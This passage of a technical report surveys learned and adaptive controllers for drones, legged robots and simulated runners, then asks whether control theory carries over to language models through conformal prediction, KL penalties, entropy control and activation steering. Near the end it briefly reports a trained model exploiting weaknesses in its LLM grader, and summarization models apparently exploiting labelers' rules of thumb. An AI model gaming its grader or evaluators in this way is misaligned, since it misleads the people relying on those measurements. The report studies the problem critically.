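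This remainder is zero when the network has a single adjustable layer, however wrong the weights are, but with several layers it is largest when the weights are furthest off and learning is most needed. Proofs for deep networks therefore assume a bound on the remainder or confine the weights to a limited region. Even then, learning can stall. If both estimates in the example start at zero, both slopes are zero, so the estimates never change.

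The right weights aren't unique either, since weights of 1 and 4 give the same output as 2 and 2. Hart and colleagues deal with this by restricting the search region and penalizing large weights. They also reuse stored data, like the concurrent learning methods in the fourth section, and prove that all weights converge to approximately the right values if the stored data are rich enough. The controller has to keep recalculating the slopes at the stored points because those slopes depend on the current weights. In simulation, their method made the network's estimate of the unknown function 40.5% to 73.6% more accurate than a baseline's, while the tracking error stayed about the same.

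### Neural-Fly

Neural-Fly, a drone controller from Caltech, keeps the linear form but learns its basis functions from flight data. It represents the aerodynamic force missing from the drone's equations as φ·a. The network φ depends on the drone's motion, and the 12 coefficients in a depend on the wind. Training takes place before the flight:

1. The drone flies random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 meters per second.
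2. A program calculates the unexplained force at each moment from the measured acceleration and the motor commands. Twelve minutes of flight give 36,000 data points.
3. The program picks one wind, fits a to a batch of its data by least squares, and adjusts φ so that the same coefficients predict a second batch. It repeats this many times across the six winds.
4. A second network learns to identify the wind from the output of φ, and the training penalizes φ when this works. Drones lean into the wind, so φ could otherwise encode the wind through the lean angle and leave a with little to adapt.

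The training takes five minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, φ stays fixed and only the coefficients adapt:

da/dt = −λ·a + P·φᵀ·(y − φ·a)/R + P·φᵀ·s

Here y is the measured unexplained force, s combines the errors in position and velocity, and R reflects the noise in y. The equation's three terms use tools from earlier sections. The first is leakage, the second is a continuous form of recursive least squares with its matrix P, and the third comes from the Lyapunov argument.

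O'Connell and colleagues prove that the tracking error converges exponentially to within a certain distance of zero, without persistent excitation. This distance grows with the network's approximation error, the noise in y, the strength of the leak and the speed at which the wind changes. However, the theorem doesn't give the size of the approximation error in an unfamiliar wind. It also assumes that the drone produces the commanded force immediately, while a real drone has to tilt first.

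In the main test, the drone flew a figure-eight 2.5 meters wide, with a lap time of 6.28 seconds. The table gives the mean position error in centimeters. INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) estimates the unexplained force directly, without basis functions.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
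| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly without learned functions | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The fourth row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same update rule with a constant in place of the network. The learned functions reduce the error by 22% to 43%. They also help in winds up to twice as strong as any in the training data, and when trained on data from a different drone about half as heavy. The error still triples as the wind speed rises from zero to 12.1 meters per second.

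The drone also flew through gates that left about 10 centimeters of clearance, in a wind of 3.1 meters per second. The theorem can't guarantee this, because it gives no error limit in centimeters. A safety filter like those in the eighth section would need such a limit. O'Connell and colleagues also leave flight near the motors' limits to future work.

### Adapting the whole network in flight

O'Connell and colleagues adapted only the coefficients because a drone's computer couldn't update a whole network as fast as the control loop ran, and because doing so could produce unpredictable outputs. Two years later, one of Neural-Fly's lead developers helped to adapt a whole network on a small Crazyflie drone. *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (He, Choudhary and Shi, 2024) first trains the network so that a single update on a short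 stretch of flight improves its predictions for the next stretch. This training doesn't require labels for the different winds. In flight, every layer adapts, and a leak pulls the weights back towards their trained values instead of towards zero.

They first prove that the drone's motion stays bounded. The network's output has a fixed limit, so its errors act like a bounded disturbance, which ordinary feedback can contain. To show that the tracking error also becomes small, they assume a bound on the remainder discussed above. They justify this assumption by arguing that training starts the weights close to good values for every wind in the training data, but this argument doesn't cover other winds. In tests with strong, changing wind, the controller beat several classic and learning-based adaptive controllers by 19% to 39%.

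*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) combined online adaptation of a neural model with predictive control on a real drone carrying 35% extra weight. The adaptive controller tracked the drone's path better than a non-adaptive baseline. This suggests that adaptation helps, but it doesn't show whether adapting a neural model is better than adapting a few coefficients.

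### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A walking robot has less time to learn than a drone, because a few bad steps can damage it. Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trains entirely in simulation and changes no weights on the robot.

The first network, the base policy, learns to walk by reinforcement learning while the simulator varies friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. The policy receives the robot's state and an eight-number summary of these conditions. An encoder, trained along with the policy, compresses 17 numbers that describe the conditions into this summary.

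A real robot can't measure those 17 numbers, so a second network learns to estimate the summary from the last half second of states and actions. The same joint command produces a different movement on a slippery floor, for instance. During this training, the simulated robot walks using the second network's imperfect estimates, so the data include stumbles as well as good walking.

On the robot, the estimate is updated 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second. The policy treats the estimate as correct, so this is again certainty equivalence with the two time scales from the first section. Kumar and colleagues give no stability proof.

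In simulation, they tested ranges of conditions slightly wider than those in training, with a change about once a second:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| One policy trained for all conditions, without a summary | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 numbers directly | 56.5% |
| Base policy without the second network | 52.1% |

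Estimating the summary lowers the success rate by less than three percentage points compared with knowing the true conditions, so most of the remaining failures come from the walking policy or the difficulty of the task rather than from poor estimates. Like the self-tuning regulator in the fourth section, the controller doesn't need the true parameters, and the fourth row shows that it does worse when it tries to estimate them.

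Kumar and colleagues then tested a real 12-kilogram robot, the Unitree A1, on surfaces it had never encountered in training. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of attempts at stairs on a hiking trail and in 80% of attempts on piles of cement and pebbles. It also carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although the training loads had gone no higher than 6 kilograms. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot began to sag at 8 kilograms. With the second network turned off, it rarely fell under heavy loads but mostly stood still.

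These results show that the method can work well beyond its training conditions, but they don't establish how reliably. The indoor tests used five trials each, and five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 45%. The robot has failed after sudden drops on stairs and when rocks blocked several legs at once. It had no camera, so it could react to an obstacle only after touching it.

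### One controller for ten drones

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) applied a similar idea to drones and tested it more widely. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a controller for each with reinforcement learning. They then trained one small network to imitate all 1,000 controllers without any information about which drone it was flying. The network has 2,084 parameters and a memory of 16 numbers that it updates at every step. As in Rapid Motor Adaptation, only this memory changes in flight.

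The memory contained an estimate of the plant. A linear formula applied to the memory predicted a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.949, although that ratio was never a training target.

The same network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a Crazyflie, it tracked a fast figure-eight with an error of 19 centimeters, compared with 17 for a network trained only for that drone. It stayed in control with mismatched propellers and with a flexible frame, neither of which appeared in training. It also recovered when switched on in mid-air at 4.5 meters per second with an empty memory.

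Eschmann and colleagues also found limits. In simulation, the network kept control of a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12 but had a large height error. The highest ratio in training was 5, and capping the drone's ratio at 5 restored excellent tracking. Some real drones bobbed slowly up and down. The researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and they suspect communication delays are the cause. Unmodeled delay can cause problems for learned controllers as well as classical ones.

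Smaller tests elsewhere support the same conclusion. In *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a real Crazyflie with a thrust-to-weight ratio outside the training range flew through gusts of up to 2.5 meters per second. The gusts added only 1.6 centimeters to its average tracking error.

The errors reported for Neural-Fly and RAPTOR's network can't be used to rank the two methods, because the drones, paths and winds were different. Neural-Fly's root-mean-square errors ranged from 3 to 9 centimeters in steady winds, while RAPTOR's network averaged 11 centimeters on a slow figure-eight and 20 on a faster one. Neural-Fly has a stability theorem but needs a reasonable model of the drone and some flight data. The evidence for RAPTOR's network is experimental, but it can fly a drone it has never flown before.

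### Reinforcement learning with an adaptive inner loop

A third design keeps the neural network and the adaptive controller separate. In *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) first train a policy by reinforcement learning on a simulated plant with the expected parameters. During operation, the simulation runs under the policy's control alongside the real plant and serves as the reference model. An adaptive inner loop makes the real plant follow it.

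Suppose a propeller loses 25% of its thrust. When the policy commands 3 newtons, the drone gets 2.25. The inner loop detects that the drone's motion differs from the simulation and raises the gain on that motor's command towards 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33, which restores the intended force without changing the neural network.

Annaswamy and colleagues prove that all signals stay bounded from any starting state and that the gap between the plant and the simulation goes to zero. The theorem requires the following:

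- The inputs can cancel the unknown terms, as in the matching condition from the third section.
- The unknown terms are linear in their parameters.
- The loss of control strength has a certain mathematical form and never reverses the inputs' effect.
- The policy keeps the simulated plant bounded.

The last condition is the part of the proof that involves the neural network. Vernade and colleagues point out that common reinforcement learning algorithms for deep networks lack convergence guarantees, so the designer usually has to rely on tests. Even if all the conditions hold, the control may not be optimal, because the inner loop restores behavior that the policy learned for an undamaged plant.

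In the simulated test, a drone had to land on a moving platform within ten seconds, at low speed and nearly level. The table gives the success rates after one propeller suddenly lost part of its thrust. The meta-learned policy is a network trained to update itself when the plant changes.

| Thrust lost | Reinforcement learning alone | Meta-learned policy | With adaptive inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
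| 0% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 74% | 78% | 88% |
| 25% | 34% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% | 54% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

In another test, the drone's mass, length and inertia varied by up to 25%, and the meta-learned policy succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 82% for the adaptive design and 48% for reinforcement learning alone. The meta-learned policy had been trained on exactly those variations, but not on the loss of a single propeller's thrust, which the adaptive design handled better. Training for a change can therefore beat adaptation when the designer anticipates the change correctly.

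The adaptive design still failed in almost half of the runs with a 50% loss. One reason is that the theorem gives no time limit, while the drone had only ten seconds. Motor limits are another. By the published figures, hovering takes about 2.9 newtons per motor, so a motor that has lost 75% of its thrust would need a command of 11.8 newtons, but the limit in one of the published runs was 10. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover these tests, because the researchers designed the inner loop from a linear model and tested it on a nonlinear drone. The runs in the table had no measurement noise.

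### The Half-Cheetah

Vernade and colleagues tried the same division of labor on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints that is a common benchmark for reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and the runner learned to run after about 200,000 steps. They then stopped updating the policy and later halved the friction in every joint, as lubrication might. Performance dropped drastically because the policy's torques were now wrong for the joints.

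But the desired gait was still right. In a second version, the policy chose target angles for the joints, and a simple controller with constant gains turned these into torques. This version matched the first version before the change and did only slightly better after it.

In the third version, an adaptive controller adjusted one gain per joint. This gain multiplies the joint's speed and can make up for lost damping, as in the third section. The reference model was a linear fit to 200,000 steps recorded before the friction changed. The controller restored the joints' original behavior closely enough for the fixed policy to work effectively again.

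To make this work, the researchers had to give up the stability guarantee. When the feet hit the ground, the joints behave in ways that no linear reference model can follow, so the usual tracking error became very large and uninformative. They replaced it with the error in predicting the next step. They also restricted the adjustable gain to a fixed range and used an adaptation gain of only 10⁻⁷, because larger values caused instability.

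The test also favored adaptation, since only the friction changed and the researchers adapted only the gain that compensates for it. A heavier leg or a weaker motor would require other gains to change as well. Vernade and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and didn't compare their method with the obvious alternative of continuing to train the policy after the change.

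## Do these methods carry over to AI that does not control a machine?

Language models and forecasting programs also adjust themselves in response to errors, but they produce text or predictions instead of controlling a machine. Much of the mathematics of adaptive control applies to them directly. The guarantees carry over best when the goal is to keep one measurable number near a target.

### The same update rules

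Most machine learning programs train by gradient descent on a loss, a measure of error. As the third section noted, adaptive update rules often have the same formula. Gaudio and colleagues show that the two fields also arrived at similar modifications:

| Adaptive control | Machine learning | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | L2 regularization | Pulls parameters towards zero |
| Dead zone | Early stopping | Stops the updates |
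| Projection | Projected gradient descent | Keeps parameters in a chosen range |
| Normalization | AdaGrad, Adam | Rescales the step size |

Leakage is mathematically the same as L2 regularization, which adds σθ²/2 to the loss. The gradient of that term is σθ, which is the leak. Control engineers use it to stop the drift that disturbances cause, while machine learning researchers use it to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Dead zones resemble early stopping less closely, because a dead zone lets adaptation resume when the error grows, whereas early stopping ends training once the error on separate test data starts to rise.

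The proofs are also related. Suppose a program learns to predict θ·φ, where φ is a measured signal and θ is unknown. Without noise, the Lyapunov argument from the third section shows that the total squared prediction error stays below a fixed limit, however long the program runs. Machine learning researchers call this constant regret. Gaudio and colleagues point out that for the same problem, the usual regret analysis of online gradient descent guarantees only that regret grows no faster than in proportion to √T, where T is the number of steps. The adaptive control bound is tighter because it assumes that one fixed θ fits the data perfectly, which is rarely true of real data.

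Ideas have also moved from control to machine learning. Nesterov's method speeds up gradient descent by using past parameter values, but Gaudio and colleagues note that many such methods become inadequate when the inputs change over time. They describe an accelerated rule from adaptive control that stays stable under these changes.

### Correcting a forecast's stated uncertainty

A forecaster can give a range instead of a single number and aim to miss only 10% of the time. A standard method, conformal prediction, makes the range wide enough to have covered 90% of a set of past outcomes. This works if new cases resemble the old ones, but the range may miss much more often if the data drift.

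Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct this with one adjustable number. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let αₜ be the miss rate that the program currently requests from the conformal method. After each outcome, the program updates it:

new αₜ = αₜ + γ·(α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss.

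The proof takes only a few lines. If αₜ falls below 0, the range becomes infinite, so the next outcome can't miss and αₜ rises. If it goes above 1, the range becomes empty, so the next outcome has to miss and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But αₜ is also a running total of the differences between the target and the actual misses, multiplied by γ. Since this total can't leave a fixed interval, the average miss rate after T steps differs from the target by at most

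(the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁, plus γ) / (γ·T)

If αₜ starts at the 10% target and γ = 0.01, the program's average miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 0.91 points after 10,000, which puts it between 9.1% and 10.9%.

This holds for any drift, even if an adversary chooses every outcome. Few results in adaptive control are this general. The program has an advantage over an autopilot because it can always make the range so wide that a miss is impossible.

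However, the bound limits an average, not the risk in any single case. Suppose a medical forecaster misses half the outcomes for a group that makes up a fifth of its patients, and none for the rest. Its overall miss rate is 10%. A program that gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would also meet the 10% target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes this guarantee as weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction, which gives each new case a 90% chance of coverage if the order of the cases doesn't matter.

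Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility with γ = 0.005. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to 90% coverage, measured over windows of 500 trading days. They showed four stocks because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. At this step size, the theorem only guarantees that average coverage over the first 500 predictions is within 0.36 of the target, so the method did much better than its worst case.

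The step size has the same tradeoff as an adaptation gain. A larger step size follows drift faster but makes the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow.

### Keeping a language model near its starting point

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained one to summarize articles and to continue stories in a chosen style (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). People compared its outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which ones they would choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to increase the predicted reward. This general approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

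The language model may drift towards unusual text for which the reward model's predictions are wrong. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward. On average, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original. It resembles leakage, except that it pulls the model's outputs towards the original's instead of pulling its parameters towards zero.

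Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore let feedback set β:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 8 nats and the measured divergence is 12, the relative error is 0.5. The rule limits this error to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in 35 updates. β stops changing only when the divergence reaches the target. The limit on the error keeps β from changing abruptly, much as a small adaptation gain would. Ziegler and colleagues gave no stability proof, but the program can measure the divergence, and a larger β should reduce it.

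The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, with the divergence multiplied by a coefficient β and no feedback rule to adjust β. Some developers omit the penalty when training models for mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answers. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing it from a standard algorithm raised a small model's average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%.

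Removing the penalty doesn't always work well. In *APO* (2025), a model that processes images as well as text learned faster without the penalty at first, but its performance later declined as it forgot earlier knowledge. *Ring-Zero* (2026) scaled this kind of training to a trillion parameters. In its comparison on a different base model, the reward crashed without the penalty, while training remained stable with it.

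Another option, from *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to replace the original model periodically with the current one, so that the penalty limits how fast the model changes rather than how far it moves in total. Adaptive penalties are still in use, for example in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which trains image generators with one.

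### Recent feedback controllers for language models

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a control loop, with the language model as the plant and reinforcement learning as the controller. It also describes research connecting control theory and language models as fragmented. The examples below use real control theory, but each proof covers a property narrower than good behavior.

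Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, control a model's entropy during training. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. If it falls too low, the model stops trying new solutions, and if it rises too high, the output becomes noisy. Training on successful answers lowers entropy, and training on failed ones raises it. The controller therefore multiplies the weight of successful answers by 1 + α and that of failed ones by 1 − α, where

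α = Kₚ × (entropy − target) + Kᵢ × (the sum of past differences)

Yang and colleagues prove that the entropy converges to its target. If the training data come from an older version of the model, the proof requires the second term, which works like the integral term that cancels a constant disturbance in the fifth section's L1 example. They show the direction of the effect when rewards take two values and the model trains on only successful or only failed answers, but real training mixes successful and failed answers. The theorem covers only entropy, so the evidence that the model solves problems better comes from mathematics benchmarks.

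Other researchers apply control to a finished model without retraining it. Activation steering adds a vector to the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to strengthen or weaken a feature such as toxicity. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats each layer of the network as a time step. It shows that common steering methods are proportional controllers, which leave a permanent error under a constant disturbance. Adding a derivative term reduces overshoot, and adding an integral term removes the part of the error that steering can reach. No choice of gains can cancel the rest of the error, as with the matching condition in the third section.

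On a model with 8 billion parameters, the method cut the share of outputs that a classifier rated toxic from 5.8% to 0.7%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 65.3% to 64.5%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 1.2%, but the gap between the two methods is about as large as the variation between runs. The proof requires that the gains be small enough and that there be a limit on how much each layer can amplify a change.

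In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that this controller is effectively open-loop because it calculates its corrections in advance. Their own controller measures the feature's strength at each layer while the model runs and corrects any difference from a target. They calculate the gains from a linear approximation of each layer and derive a worst-case bound on the tracking error. The bound applies to the feature's strength inside the network, not to whether a reader would find the text toxic. Their controller isn't adaptive in this report's sense either, because its gains stay fixed.

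*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) considers AI agents that can tune a controller, switch strategies, call outside tools and revise their own goals. Each of these uses up part of a shared stability margin. Suppose deviations in the loop die out at a rate of 1 per second when the agent changes nothing. If adaptation uses up 0.3 of this margin and delays 0.2, 0.5 is left for switching. If each switch can double the Lyapunov function, switches must be at least ln 2/0.5 ≈ 1.4 seconds apart on average. Doubling the delays, perhaps because the agent calls slower tools, raises this minimum average gap to 2.3 seconds.

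In a small simulation without adaptation or delay, the formula required 1.3 seconds between switches, and the loop became unstable at about 1.2. The figures agree well, but the simulated plant had two states and a simple switching rule instead of a language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for language models, and they set the ambiguity of language to zero in their equations. The plant in their theory is a physical system, so applying the result to an agent that only writes code or email would require a different definition of stability.

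### Do the classical assumptions hold?

The stability proofs in the third section assume that the designer knows the form of the equations. A language model's developer knows every equation and every parameter value, and Skifstad and colleagues use these to calculate their gains. But nobody has an equation that connects those parameters to honesty or helpfulness. Steering methods instead use a direction in the network, estimated from the average difference between, say, toxic and harmless examples. This assumes that different features lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and Skifstad and colleagues note that other features can still affect the measurement. The classical proofs also require that some parameter setting meets the goal, but no comparable result shows that any setting makes a model helpful and honest in every conversation.

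Measuring the error is even harder. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, where random guessing would give 25%. More data can average out random disagreement but not a shared bias. The researchers' summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb that the labelers relied on.

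Feedback can't correct a bias in its own sensor. If an airspeed sensor reads 10% low, an autopilot will steadily hold the aircraft above its target speed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar problem when one language model graded another during training. The trained model exploited weaknesses in the grader, according to a stronger judge. Varying the KL penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 left the exploitation much the same. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it provides no information about which changes are improvements.

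The designer must also know which way an adjustment pushes the result. This is clear for the width of a forecast range and usually for the KL penalty and entropy, but less clear for behavior. One of the simpler steering methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested reduced toxicity from 5.8% to 5.6% according to the classifier, but increased it from 15.0% to 15.7% according to a language model acting as judge. Nussbaum's method can stabilize a plant when the direction is unknown, but only by pushing hard both ways. On a public chatbot, such trials could make the output more toxic.

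Finally, the robust versions of the proofs need bounded disturbances. A user's message is technically bounded because it has a maximum length, but adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that bounded disturbances cause bounded errors inside the network, but even a small internal error could change an agent's choice between keeping a file and deleting it. Adaptive conformal inference avoids the problem by counting every error as 0 or 1, but this treats a near miss and a disaster as equally bad.

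### Certificates or benchmarks?

Miroslav Krstic, one of the developers of adaptive backstepping, argues that learning researchers should still study these results. In the abstract of a talk for Caltech's *Control Meets Learning Seminar* (2021), Krstic calls the results a "veritable checklist" of properties that future learning-based controllers should try to guarantee. The list also includes properties that adaptive control researchers have shown or judged to be hopeless, which could save others from trying to achieve them.

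The checklist can be useful even without a proof. A developer whose language model keeps learning from its users could ask what happens when the users' requests stop varying. In the fourth section, parameters drifted in directions the data didn't test. The forgetting reported in *APO* may be a related problem, since training on reasoning tasks puts little direct pressure on a model to keep its other abilities.

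The main objection is that general methods have succeeded without this kind of theory. Vernade and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson," the observation that general-purpose methods with massive computation eventually outperform hand-engineered features. Lyapunov functions are also built by hand. Vernade and colleagues stress how much skill this takes and note that researchers have devoted thousands of papers to it over three decades. Nobody has built a Lyapunov function that covers a language model's general behavior, yet developers have made these models highly capable.

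Vernade and colleagues trace the disagreement to where each field does its experiments. Control engineers work on physical plants, where a failure can cause serious damage, so they expect a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly work in simulators, where a program can fail millions of times, so they judge methods by benchmarks. Training a language model is closer to working in a simulator. If the reward crashes, the developers lose time and computing power but can return to a saved copy. An agent that has sent an email or spent a customer's money can't always undo it, so the case for certificates is stronger after deployment than during training.

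A certificate covers every case that meets its assumptions, but it may not hold for the real system if an assumption is false. Vernade and colleagues point out that control theory has designs that are optimal in theory but not robust, and are therefore often unusable. A benchmark tests the real system, but only on a sample of cases, so even a perfect score can't rule out rare failures, and users' requests may differ from the test prompts.

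Adaptive conformal inference adds a small feedback loop, with a proof, to a predictor of any size, without needing to know how the predictor works. The same could be done for other quantities that a program can measure after every case and push in a known direction. Honesty and helpfulness don't currently meet either condition, so developers still depend mainly on tests for them.
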